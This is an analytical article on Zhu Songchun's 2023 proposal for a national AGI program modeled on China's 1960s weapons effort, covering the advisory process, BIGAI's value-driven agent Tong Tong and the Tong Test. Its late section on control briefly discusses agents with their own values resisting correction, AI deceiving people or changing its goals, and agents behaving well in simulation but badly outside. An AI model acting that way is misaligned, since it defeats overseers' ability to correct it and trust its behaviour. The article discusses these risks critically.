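# Zhu Songchun's proposal for a Chinese national AGI program on the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" model

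## Zhu Songchun, the Two Sessions and the 1960s weapons program

Zhu Songchun is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the Beijing city government and two national ministries support. In March 2023 he proposed that the Chinese state pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, the way it had once pursued nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. That earlier program, called "Two Bombs, One Satellite", ran from the 1950s to the 1970s. Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national body that advises the government but cannot legislate. The full text is not public, so outsiders know of it from press reports and translations.

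### Zhu's career and the founding of BIGAI

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996. After short spells at Stanford and Ohio State, he joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, according to *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Peking University. His field was computer vision, in which researchers try to make machines work out what is in a scene from an image of it. In 2003 he and his co-workers won the Marr Prize, the field's highest honor, for a study of image parsing, which breaks an image into its component visual patterns.

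His interests later widened from seeing to reasoning and acting. At UCLA he ran a center for vision, cognition, learning and autonomous robots. In 2019 his team published a study of how robots can earn people's trust by explaining what they are doing. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the project.

Zhu moved back to China in the autumn of 2020, after 28 years in the United States. *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward artificial general intelligence"), a brochure from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), dates his return to September, but Zhu said October in an interview for *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, a 2021 Peking University article on the AGI classes he set up at Peking and Tsinghua universities. He became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took chairs at both universities. He also founded BIGAI, a non-profit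 backed by the city of Beijing, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education.

Peking University admitted 26 undergraduates to its first class in January 2021, and Tsinghua planned to take 30. Zhu started with teaching because he thought China could not build an AI research force by hiring from abroad alone. In the same interview, he predicted that AGI would be the focus of international competition for the next 10 to 20 years and called it a "main battlefield" for China. He made this strategic argument more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so before the excitement over chatbots that surrounded his proposal in 2023. He also had a different kind of AGI in mind, one with values at its center.

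### What a CPPCC proposal can do

The CPPCC meets every March alongside the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and the two meetings together are called the Two Sessions. Zhu belongs to the CPPCC's 14th National Committee, which held its first session in March 2023. Under the CPPCC's charter (CPPCC, 2018), the committee's functions are political consultation, democratic oversight and taking part in the deliberation of state affairs, all under the leadership of the Communist Party. Its members attend the NPC as non-voting observers.

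The NPC has little independence either. *Two Sessions on AI*, Yu's 2024 survey for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as a body that mostly obeys party directives. Yu says the Two Sessions do give a hearing to people who rose outside the political machine, such as professors and the heads of technology companies. They can put a national policy idea on record, and the press will report it.

The formal way to do this is to submit a proposal, which is a written suggestion. According to China Daily, proposals can come from members, alone or jointly; from groups of members during the annual session; from the political parties and mass organizations that belong to the CPPCC; or from its special committees. Most come from members. Of the 5,005 proposals that the National Committee accepted at its March 2026 session, People's Daily (2026) counted 4,502 from members and 503 from groups and organizations.

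The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee based its rules on the national regulations, so they give a good idea of how proposals are handled. Its *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) requires a proposal to deal with a single matter and contain facts, analysis and concrete suggestions. A committee screens each proposal and can decline to file it on any of thirteen grounds, including state secrets. The committee also does not file academic discussion, the promotion of a particular product, or a text with no concrete suggestion, which could be a problem for a scientist who runs an institute.

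If the proposal passes, the committee assigns it to the government or party body responsible for the subject, or to a lead body and several supporting ones. That body has to answer in writing, with the approval of its head, and in Guizhou no later than the end of October. If it turns the suggestion down, it has to explain why. A member who is unhappy with the answer can say so, and the committee should then ask for a fresh look or a fuller explanation. Nothing in the procedure obliges anyone to carry out what the member asked for. (The National Committee revised its own regulations in August 2025, as China Daily's *2025 highlights* (2026) records, so a proposal from 2023 came under an earlier version.)

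CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international arm, reported that the CPPCC received 5,621 proposals in 2023, filed 4,791 and reached a "handling rate" of 99.9 percent. CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) explains that every proposal must get an answer whether or not the government adopts it, so the rate measures replies. The share of proposals used in policy is more telling. According to the government's spokesperson, quoted in People's Daily (2024), central government departments handled 12,480 suggestions and proposals from the two bodies in 2023 and drew on some 4,700 of them, a little over a third, for more than 2,000 policy measures. Even then, a measure can draw on a proposal while leaving out its main request.

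The ministry that receives a proposal also matters. The finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, attract the most proposals. Su (2016) reported more than 1,500 related to the finance ministry and some 1,100 related to the NDRC in a single year, compared with a few hundred for several other ministries, including the science ministry. An AI proposal would naturally go to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and at least one had done so before Zhu's. China Daily's *AI proposal spotlighted in Zheng Jianbang’s visit to MOST* reports that CPPCC members visited the ministry in late 2020 to check on that proposal's progress.

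Yu notes that the public has no access to the texts of proposals. The state has pushed for more openness, but mainly about the replies. Xinhua's *Authority demands transparency in handling lawmakers' suggestions* (2014) reports a circular from the State Council, China's cabinet, that urged departments to disclose what they had done about proposals. The Chaozhou Municipal Government's *潮州市人民政府办公室转发广东省人民政府办公厅关于做好人大代表建议和政协提案办理结果公开工作的通知* (2016) required offices to publish summaries of their replies from 2016 and full replies from 2017, but it left officials discretion. They first asked the member whether the reply could be made public, and they could withhold it if they gave the city government a reason. The Guizhou rules mention publishing the proposals themselves, but only as something to advance in an orderly way.

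The press is therefore the main source. Members give interviews during the session, and newspapers print summaries and extracts, often several versions of the same proposal. A passage in the press is decent evidence that the member made the point, but a point's absence is much weaker evidence that the member left it out, because a reporter with a few hundred words will keep the striking comparison and drop the rest.

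### How Two Bombs, One Satellite worked

Zhu's proposal drew a striking comparison with the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" weapons program, whose name is slightly misleading in English. The Chinese word *dan* can mean a bomb or a missile, and the two "bombs" are usually taken to be the nuclear weapon and the missile that carries it. Wu (2024) accordingly describes a combined nuclear, rocket and satellite program.

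*China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, by the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung (2025), is the fullest account of how the 1960s weapons program fits into later Chinese policy. Cheung points out that China in the mid-1950s was poor, damaged by war and short of scientists. Its leaders could not afford to modernize everything, so they gave major funding only to a few projects that they judged vital to national security. Most of that money went to nuclear deterrence.

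Choosing priorities was easier than coordinating the work, because the Chinese bureaucracy and economy were fragmented and a bomb needed uranium, special metals, instruments, railway wagons and mathematicians from all over them. In 1962 the party leadership set up the Central Special Commission, chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, to oversee the whole portfolio. A body at that level could settle disputes between ministries and take people and materials from other work. Cheung adds that such drives were easy to justify because the country was on a war footing and faced acute threats from abroad.

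The results came quickly. China exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966. It tested its first hydrogen bomb on June 17, 1967, two years and eight months after the atomic one, and launched its first satellite into orbit on April 24, 1970. Each stage had a clear test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded or the satellite reached orbit.

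The weapons program also invented new technology at a time when most of Chinese industry and research copied foreign designs. Cheung argues that the weapons scientists could not copy because they had no access to foreign technology (Soviet help, which had mattered in the early years, ended in 1960). But the invention was largely limited to laboratory work. The program produced working prototypes without creating an industry, and China's output of strategic weapons remained low throughout the Mao period.

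The program's financial cost is hard to establish because the program was secret, and money is a poor measure in a planned economy, where the state could simply assign an engineer or a shipment of steel. The shortages elsewhere are easier to see. Funding a handful of projects left little for the others, so being chosen mattered a great deal. The rest of Chinese science fared much worse that decade. Wu notes that the Chinese Academy of Sciences shut down in 1966 and that many scientists suffered intense persecution. The hydrogen bomb and the satellite both came after that closure, which shows that the state could protect a priority project from the damage done to other research, but is little evidence of whether the same system was good for science.

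Several of the program's leading figures had trained in the United States. Qian Xuesen, who became one of its heads, returned to China in 1955. The physicist Deng Jiaxian, who spent his career on nuclear weapons, had earned his doctorate at Purdue University. The China Project's *For science, or the 'motherland'?* recounts that foreign students in the United States could not study weapons technology, so Deng's generation learned basic physics. University of Chicago Magazine's *When Scientists Become Soldiers* mentions a memoir of Deng by his friend, the physicist Chen Ning Yang, that Chinese middle-school pupils read in government-issued textbooks. For a Chinese audience, then, "Two Bombs, One Satellite" brings to mind scientists who came home from America, as Zhu did after 28 years, as well as a way of organizing research.

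### The old whole-of-nation system and the new one

The general name for the method is the whole-of-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), in which the party-state gathers whatever resources it needs from across the country for one purpose. It fell out of favor after Mao's death, when Deng Xiaoping turned to economic growth and cut strategic research hard. Cheung writes that even high-level programs of that period had shoestring budgets. Weapons research revived after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, the idea spread well beyond weapons. Xi told leading scientists in 2016 that China's greatest advantage was its ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things".

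At a Central Committee meeting in October 2019, the party adopted a "new whole-of-nation system" for developing core technologies "under a socialist market economy". The pandemic delayed it. In September 2022 a party commission under Xi passed a resolution that explained the concept in detail and identified "better integration between a proactive government and an efficient market" as what was new.

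The old system usually gave a project to a single research organization within one industry. Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites argue that this no longer suits fields that cut across disciplines, such as AI and quantum technology, and that teams from many sectors should compete to take part. Their model is Chang'e 4, a Moon mission that took research bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry. The new system also seeks part of its funding from companies and markets, whereas the old one relied on the state. Its typical unit is the innovation consortium, in which a state-owned enterprise leads universities, institutes and private firms. Beijing has set up about two dozen of these at the central level.

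The position on foreign technology is less clear. The 2022 resolution refers to combining self-reliance with international cooperation, which the bomb builders did not have. But Cheung reads current policy as a sign that Chinese leaders expect to lose access to Western science and technology permanently. If he is right, the new system will have to work without that access, as the old one did, which is the similarity its designers least wanted.

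At the top, China's research system already strongly resembles that of the 1960s. In March 2023, the month of Zhu's proposal, the party announced a Central Science and Technology Commission to set national research tasks and coordinate the bodies that carry them out. Cheung sees this as an almost complete return to the centralized party leadership of the Cold War, though over a research system that is far larger, more commercial and more entangled with the rest of the world than the one Zhou Enlai managed.

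Zhu has also borrowed the vocabulary for his own institute, BIGAI. Its brochure gives the "new whole-of-nation system" as its organizing model. In the division of labor it describes, university professors do exploratory research with their students and postdoctoral researchers, BIGAI builds the shared platforms and the integrated AI system, and joint laboratories with companies take the results into industry. This is a sensible way to run a large research group, but it is very different from a commission under the premier that could take engineers and materials from other ministries.

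## What the proposal asked for

### The date and the surviving text

Zhu made his proposal at the start of the 2023 Two Sessions. The fullest account in English is ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a roundup that includes a translated Chinese press report about him. The report mentions the CPPCC's opening ceremony on March 4 but gives no year, and the CPPCC opened on that date in both 2023 and 2024.

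The contents suggest that the proposal dates from 2023. Zhu said ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had only just appeared, and he gave Microsoft's spending on OpenAI "as of 2022". The same roundup covers a proposal by Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, for a Chinese version of the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership. Peng (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, reported Zhou's plans for that proposal on March 2, 2023. In writing about the 2024 session, Yu recalls that some delegates had "cheered for an AGI moonshot" the year before.

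American sources support this date. On January 17, 2024, almost seven weeks before the 2024 session opened, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) published part of a letter that quotes Zhu in what looks like another translation of the same lines. A profile in The Guardian also dates the proposal to 2023. Zhu made a different pitch in March 2024. In remarks printed in *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), he called AGI a typical example of "new quality productive forces", a government slogan of the time, and did not mention weapons.

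The press report attributes only one sentence to the proposal. In it, Zhu suggests that China raise AGI development to the level of a present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite" and seize the high ground in technology and industry. The reporter presents the rest, including the reasons and the detailed request, as Zhu's remarks. These remarks probably match the proposal closely, but some of the wording may come from an interview.

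### Zhu's reasons

Zhu called AGI the "strategic high ground" of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years, the same period he had given in 2021. He said its influence was equivalent to the "atomic bomb" in the field of information technology. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party omitted the reference to information technology and wrote that Zhu had called the AI race "equivalent in military importance" to the race for the bomb. The committee was investigating American grants to Zhu, so it had some reason to prefer the more alarming version.

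Zhu did raise the military side himself, listing it first among four fields that AGI would disrupt, followed by industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation". Social governance is the official term for how the authorities keep order and run services in everyday life. Cognitive confrontation is a Chinese military term for the struggle over what people perceive and believe, including propaganda and defenses against it. In ChinaTalk's translation, Zhu doesn't explain how AGI would change any of the four. His comparison with the bomb therefore rests on the number of fields AGI would affect, although the bomb mattered because of its enormous effect on one.

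Zhu said that six months earlier many Chinese experts had considered AGI unreachable, and that ChatGPT had made the public feel it was close. He argued that if China were the first to build a truly general intelligence, it would hold the "ace in the hole" in international technological competition. The wording in the House committee's translation is stronger: China would then "become the winner" of that competition.

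China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, 19 years after the United States, and it still got the deterrent it wanted. If AGI were like the bomb in this respect, coming fifth would be good enough. Zhu's argument therefore works only if the leader in AGI can keep or extend its lead. One could argue that a small lead would grow because AGI would speed up research, including research on AI, but his reported remarks don't include that step.

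### The American figures

Zhu warned that the gap between China and the United States might keep widening, and the press report cites American spending as evidence. Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and would invest another $10 billion over the next few years. The United States had put more than $2 billion into university laboratories working on AGI "in recent years".

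Slashdot's *OpenAI Expects 'To Raise a Lot More Over Time' From Microsoft* quotes a Financial Times extract that also gives the $10 billion figure, as part of a multiyear agreement. The university figure is harder to check because the only source given for it is "a credible public document". American agencies fund most of this work under other names, such as computer vision or robotics, so the total depends on which grants one counts. Zhu himself had led research with at least $30 million in federal grants, according to a Newsweek finding cited by the House committee.

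Even if all the figures are right, they don't measure a gap, because there is no Chinese figure to compare them with. They are also an odd argument for a state program, since about $13 billion of the $15 billion came, or was due to come, from a single company. Zhou Hongyi concluded from the same partnership that China should pair its large technology companies with research institutes. Zhu could reply that the state would have to step in if Chinese companies would not take a risk of that size.

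A large gap in resources remained three years later. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites his remarks.

### Three kinds of cluster

Zhu asked China to plan and establish, at the national level, "domestically controlled" clusters for AGI research and development, for industry and for funding, which together would cover the whole chain. The request is one sentence long in the translation.

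In Chinese industrial policy, a cluster is a concentration of companies, laboratories and suppliers in one field, often in one region. "Domestically controlled" is probably a translation of *zizhu kekong*, a stock phrase for technology that a foreign government cannot cut off. The obvious worry in early 2023 was chips, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China the previous October, but Zhu's reported remarks don't mention chips. The proposal is vaguest about the funding clusters, by which Zhu presumably meant a group of investment funds, some with state money in them, that would support AGI work from the laboratory to the finished product.

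Zhu also had a personal stake in the answer through his own institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Zhu compares BIGAI's own project with the weapons program. In ChinaTalk's translation, he is talking about China's development of AGI as a whole. A national program and more support for BIGAI are different requests, but they would have overlapped a great deal in practice, because any official who took up the proposal would have thought of BIGAI first. CSET describes it as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission, with premises for a staff of 1,000.

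### The proposal beside the 1960s program

The reported remarks are short, and they leave out most of what made the weapons program distinctive.

| | Two Bombs, One Satellite | Zhu's proposal, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nuclear weapons, missiles to carry them and a satellite | AGI, before any other country |
| Command | A special commission under the premier | National planning, with no mention of who would be in charge |
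| Money | State funds, plus direct allocation of people and materials | Funding clusters, with no amount |
| Timetable | First atomic test two years after the commission began work | No deadline, only a competition lasting ten to twenty years |
| Secrecy | Secret from the start | Blank |
| Test of success | An explosion, a missile on target, a satellite in orbit | Blank |

The reporter may have left out some of these details. The full text could well name a ministry or a sum of money that the newspaper had no room for. The most serious omission is who would command the program, since "national level" could mean anything from a body as powerful as Zhou Enlai's commission to a mention in a planning document.

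Nothing in Zhu's reported remarks suggests that he wanted to keep the whole program secret, and he works openly himself. He gives interviews and recruits from foreign universities, and CSET could study his institute from published materials. Secrecy would also fit badly with industrial clusters, whose companies have to find customers. The military uses he listed might still need secrecy at some point.

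### Does the comparison fit AGI?

It is easy to tell whether a nuclear test has worked. In China's 1966 missile test, the warhead traveled from Jiuquan in Gansu province to a target in the Xinjiang desert, according to UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024). Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that Danny Stillman, an American weapons-intelligence official who visited China's nuclear sites, thought China had equaled American knowledge of nuclear weapons with only four percent as many tests. Stillman credited "singular purpose", which requires people to agree on a goal, but he also credited espionage and genius, so good organization was only part of the explanation.

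Researchers disagree on what AGI is, and even CSET's definitions vary. Its summary on BIGAI defines AGI as software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on "most tasks", while *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "most or all tasks". Matching humans on all tasks rather than most could take many more years of work.

The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, makes this worse because it can mean either human-level AGI or AI with many uses. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence is not Merely About Technological Competition*, a January 2025 article on Zhu's views, CSET's translators point out the ambiguity, and they chose "general purpose" for the title. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, a 2026 Chinese article, reviews competing definitions of AGI and tests of how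 general a system is. It recommends that AI development aim mainly at "trustworthy and usable AI".

This is a practical problem for a state program because officials could fund it for years without knowing how close it was to AGI, or announce success with a system that most researchers would not call AGI. They would also need a test, and the people best qualified to design it would be the scientists whose work was being tested.

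In the 1960s, the Chinese state was the only customer for its bombs. In AI, companies lead the work and have their own investors and customers. Peng reports Zhou Hongyi's view that feedback from users helps improve the models. A commission that ordered these companies onto a single state project could lose some of that feedback. Zhu's request for industrial clusters suggests that he wanted companies involved, but the weapons program he took as his model never created an industry.

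China's bomb builders knew that a bomb was possible because four other countries had exploded one. In 2023 nobody had built AGI, and researchers disagreed about how to do it. According to CSET, Zhu considers large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, misguided as a method and not economically feasible. Concentrating resources is risky when experts disagree this much, because the state may put nearly everything into the wrong approach. I don't think this invalidates the comparison, since a concentrated program can still fund several approaches.

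In January 2025, Zhu urged China to explore several paths to AGI at once. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb program, had likewise tried several methods of enriching uranium in parallel.

The best defense of Zhu is that he wanted AGI near the top of the state's priorities, with ministries, universities and companies working to a common plan, but did not want to run AI research like a 1960s weapons bureau. His wording supports this reading. He asked China to "elevate" AGI to the level of the weapons program, and he wanted several clusters, which is very different from a single chain of command. CSET likewise understands the comparison as one of "importance", and The Guardian describes it as a call for the same "strategic urgency".

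This is probably what Zhu meant, but it leaves difficult decisions unresolved. Making one program a priority means giving up other things, as it did in the 1960s, and in his reported remarks Zhu doesn't name anything China should give up for AGI. Coordination requires someone with the authority to overrule ministries and, now, large private companies. Yu quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher who used the same comparison in 2024 for the narrower job of pooling China's scattered computing power. For that job, officials can count computers and decide who uses them. To coordinate work on AGI, they would first have to choose a definition, and then decide how much money should go to methods that Zhu thinks are wrong.

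## The AI Zhu wants built, and the place of values in it

### What Zhu means by AGI

Zhu defines AGI as an agent that can do an unlimited range of everyday tasks, finds tasks for itself, and is driven by its own values. Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024) reports that he gave this definition to reporters at the 2024 Two Sessions. He has mostly kept to it since. The journalist Yuan Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, quotes his phrase for finding tasks, "seeing what needs to be done". Chinese speakers use it to describe, for example, someone who notices an empty teapot and fills it without being asked.

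The definition includes values because an agent has to choose among tasks. An ordinary room offers hundreds of things to do, and if nobody gives an order, the agent needs a way to rank them, much as a hungry child looks for food before toys. Values in this sense are closer to drives than to morals, which Zhu treats as a further requirement. In an interview with Tencent Technology (2026), he said that a general agent must also act in line with human values and social norms, and know what it should not do.

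None of the three abilities implies a particular level of skill, and a healthy five-year-old has them all. This is a problem for the 2023 proposal, because a machine with a child's abilities would be a major scientific achievement but would not have the strategic importance of an atomic bomb. The strategic argument depends on the more common definition, in which AGI matches people across all intellectual work. Zhu used that definition in a People's Daily essay (2026) that October.

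Zhu's theory uses two functions, V and U. In BIGAI's brochure, V stands for the agent's subjective values, or "heart", and U for the state and laws of the physical and social world, or "reason". V should drive U. Zhu also uses C for the cognitive architecture that organizes information and decisions. His slogan for the whole project is "giving machines a heart".

He doesn't always use the letters in the same way. In the Tencent interview, U means the agent's abilities, but in the People's Daily essay it covers both scientific models and ethical norms. Oddly, under the essay's definition, an agent could know every ethical norm, as it knows that water boils, without caring about any of them.

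### The quarrel with large language models

Most leading AI companies have improved their language models by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhu thinks this alone will never produce AGI. He told Tencent Technology that language models mainly capture statistical links within language and have no stable picture of the world, no causal reasoning and no goals of their own. His 2025 book compares them to a brain in a vat, which can talk but has no contact with the things it talks about. He also argues that a system's architecture limits what training can achieve, just as the kind of brain an animal has limits what it can be taught.

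The comparison with animals is weak because nobody knows how far language models can improve. Zhu took this position when ChatGPT came out, and he accepts that the models have since become better at conversation and at using tools. By 2026 they were working as agents on long tasks, and he was objecting to their accuracy, long-term planning and cost, all of which can improve gradually. His point about goals is stronger, because a language model usually works on what somebody has asked for. Tencent's reporter adds that leading Chinese companies don't necessarily expect language models to lead to AGI, but regard them as the most efficient technology available now.

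BIGAI calls its approach "small data, big task". The institute wants an agent to learn as a child does, from little experience, and to apply what it learns widely. Its researchers build assumptions about causes and people's intentions into the agent so that it learns more from each observation.

### A worked example: the scout game

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2022), published in July 2022 by Zhu and colleagues at UCLA, BIGAI and Peking University, describes a game that shows how this can work. A human commander was in charge of three robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more tiles or collect gold bricks. The experimenters told the commander, but not the scouts, how much each goal mattered as a percentage. The commander could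 not enter the map or steer the scouts.

In each round, every scout proposed a move and explained it, and the commander accepted or rejected each proposal. Suppose time counts for 70 percent and each of the other goals for 10 percent. One scout proposes a detour to collect gold, and the commander says no. The program then lowers its estimate of how much gold matters. It also takes into account the other answers the commander could have given. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no, and the program assumes that a helpful commander will tend to pick the combination that teaches the scouts most, so each answer carries more information than a yes or no alone.

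The commander gave feedback in 18 rounds on average, or about 54 yes-or-no answers, which is very little data. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the task, with 4,096 options at each of 35 planning steps, had about 10¹²⁶ possible plans, compared with 10¹²³ possibilities for chess.

The scouts could learn from so few answers because the researchers had built in the four goals that could matter. The scouts had to find only the percentages, and since these add up to 100, just three of them were independent. Nobody can list in advance everything a family cares about, so it is much less clear that the method would work in an ordinary home.

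The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of explanation. They measured how close the scouts came to the true percentages, how well people thought the scouts had understood them, and how much they trusted the system. The scouts inferred the commander's priorities during play, and people could follow the scouts' reasoning. But some explanations that helped people work with the scouts did not necessarily make those people feel better understood.

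The paper calls this "value alignment". BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) explains the term as mutual understanding, in which the person can tell why the robot acts as it does and the robot can infer the person's reasons. AI safety researchers usually mean something more demanding, namely that a system pursues what people actually want, even when nobody is checking. The game could not test this because its scouts had no wishes that competed with the commander's, and the experimenters supplied the commander's "values" as mission settings.

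Later researchers adopted the idea that people and robots learn from each other. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites the game as evidence for this idea but studies the reverse arrangement, in which a robot makes recommendations and a person decides whether to follow them. In its best-known project, BIGAI went further and gave an agent values of its own.

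### Tong Tong and the Tong Test

That agent is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that BIGAI presented in 2024 as the world's first AGI prototype. Zhu described its development in a March 2026 conversation with the CGTN host Tian Wei, published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. At first its world was a tabletop with toys, where it learned to pick things up and stack them. BIGAI then added a room to move around in, an apartment with parents and grandparents, a younger brother, and a kindergarten. By 2026 it lived in an "AI Town", where one of its tasks was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat.

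BIGAI's claims have grown as well. In March 2024 Zhu credited Tong Tong with the "complete neural and value system" of a child of three or four. In a speech that China Science Daily (2026) published that June, he said that after three versions it had reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. A single age is a poor summary, because software can be far ahead of a child in one ability and far behind in another. Tencent's reporter is more careful, writing that by the team's own measure some of Tong Tong's abilities have reached that level. BIGAI's brochure also says that Tong Tong learns more efficiently than data-driven large models, acts more independently and is easier to explain.

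Zhu's measure of such an AI is the Tong Test, which he and nine colleagues published in the journal *Engineering* in 2023. It evaluates an agent through what the paper's subtitle calls "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions". BIGAI modeled the test on infant development tests. It has five levels, L1 to L5, and assesses the agent's values at each level, along with its abilities in vision, language, cognition, movement and learning.

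The agent takes the test in a simulated world with objects and other people in it. This is a sensible way to examine values, because a system that gives the right answer about sharing on a written test may still not share in a simulated kindergarten. Zhu also told Yuan Yuan that the test could help with AI safety and governance. One can imagine a rule requiring an agent to reach a certain level before it is allowed into people's homes. However, an agent might behave well in a simulation and badly outside it, and BIGAI built the agent Tong Tong, the simulator and the exam.

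Other agents have since done less well in BIGAI's simulator. *TongSIM* (2025) presents an open version with 115 indoor scenes and large city environments. Agents based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) or on language models that also process images did well on particular tasks but were much weaker at long-term planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms.

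*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in the same simulator, with a household agent in a home containing 94 objects. The agent's character is a list of scores on seven values, which the designers adapted from a standard psychological inventory by Shalom Schwartz. A high score on one of them, for example, gives the agent a strong drive to manage its hunger, energy and comfort. The designers left out power because an agent living alone has nobody to dominate. Parts of the system run on language models, so the two approaches are less opposed in practice than Zhu's speeches suggest.

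### Did the proposal include safeguards?

The ChinaTalk excerpts from Zhu's 2023 proposal don't ask for ethical safeguards, even though values are central to his idea of AGI. No fuller text has turned up in the Chinese press. Another CPPCC member in the same roundup, Professor Kou Gang, called for ethical norms and legal red lines for generative AI, so members could evidently raise the subject that week and reporters were willing to print it. The absence of safeguards from Zhu's excerpts is therefore slightly stronger evidence that he didn't ask for them, though a reporter could still have cut a paragraph on ethics.

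Zhu talked about safety a year later, at the March 2024 session, where he said that China could find a technological path suited to its own conditions, so that AGI would develop safely and benefit humanity. CGTN reports the remark, as do Ma and colleagues. It expresses a hope and does not mention a regulator, a test or a limit on what developers may build. It is also not evidence of what he put in the proposal the year before.

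Zhu's claim that a general agent needs values is an engineering claim. If he is right, an agent can't find its own tasks without values, but bad values would serve that purpose as well as good ones. A government that accepted the whole theory would still have to decide what safeguards to require.

BIGAI now does some work on safeguards. Its 2026 brochure describes a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and standards, which studies how to model an agent's values, how to align its output with people's values, and how the law should regulate robots' behavior. The institute also lists expert advice on AI legislation among the laboratory's results.

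### Would an agent with its own values be harder to control?

An agent that chooses its own tasks seems harder to control than one that waits for orders. If its values are slightly wrong, it will act on them without being asked. It may also resist correction, because new values would stop it from achieving its current goals.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) asked a US Senate subcommittee how people can keep power forever over entities that will become more powerful than they are. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and has worked on brain-inspired AI, warns in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* that AI able to evolve by itself might change its goal or deceive people without their noticing. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that humans must never forget their responsibility to control AI, the news site Guancha (2026)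 reported.

The scout game avoided much of this problem. Its robots were not given the commander's goals at the start and had to keep checking what the commander wanted. Yuan and colleagues open their paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. The warning applies more directly to Tong Tong because it starts with values of its own.

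Zhu discusses values most fully in his People's Daily essay. He expects large numbers of agents with their own consciousness and judgment to enter society and form their own value systems. He thinks the way a civilization brings them up, through its values, ethical norms and culture, decides their long-term direction. His example is Tong Tong, which began with its own values, then learned to understand other people's, and finally formed collective ones. He calls this a move from "I" to "we".

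This argument has some merit, because an agent with good values has a reason to refuse a harmful order that a purely obedient machine would carry out. But upbringing doesn't always work, which is why societies also have courts and police. In these statements, Zhu doesn't explain how people would detect that an agent's values had gone wrong, or how they would stop the agent. In his June 2026 speech, he asked how humans could keep their agency as machines become more capable, but then talked mostly about education, work and people's need for better moral judgment.

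He is also inconsistent about whose values the agents should learn. BIGAI's brochure describes Chinese values as closer to the "ultimate social ethics" toward which human civilization is evolving. The People's Daily essay rejects the idea that any civilization is superior and wants AI systems to respect each country's own values. Under the essay's approach, an agent could be perfectly aligned with one country's values and still be dangerous to another, which is a serious problem if AGI really is comparable to the bomb.

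### Several routes and one national program

Zhu's account of the competition with the United States has also changed since 2023. In the January 2025 interview with Yuan Yuan, he said that innovation requires "independence of thought". In his view, Americans had spread a story that no other country could overcome the barriers of data, chips and computing power, which damaged confidence elsewhere and drew capital to the United States. He wanted China to stop reacting to this story and quoted a saying of Mao's about fighting on one's own terms, which the translators render as "you do you, and I'll do me".

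In March 2026, Zhu told Tian Wei that most people in companies who talked about AGI had done no deep research on it and used the term to raise money. That July, he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since 2019. In the text published by The Intellectual (2026), he described the AI boom as a bubble and as the joint work of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He took falling technology shares as support for his doubts about language models, but share prices are poor evidence on whether a method can reach AGI. As Zhu pointed out, the fiber-optic networks built during the dot-com bubble stayed useful for decades after the crash.

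This is a change from 2023, when he cited Microsoft's billions as a reason for China to hurry. In the same speech he criticized Washington for an "AI Manhattan Project" that would turn AGI into a strategic weapon against China. That criticism is in tension with his own comparison to the bomb. He could reply that the competition is real and that the Americans have chosen the wrong technology. He is still interested in the competition. He cited a temporary American order of June 2026, which cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most advanced models, as a reason for China to control its own technology.

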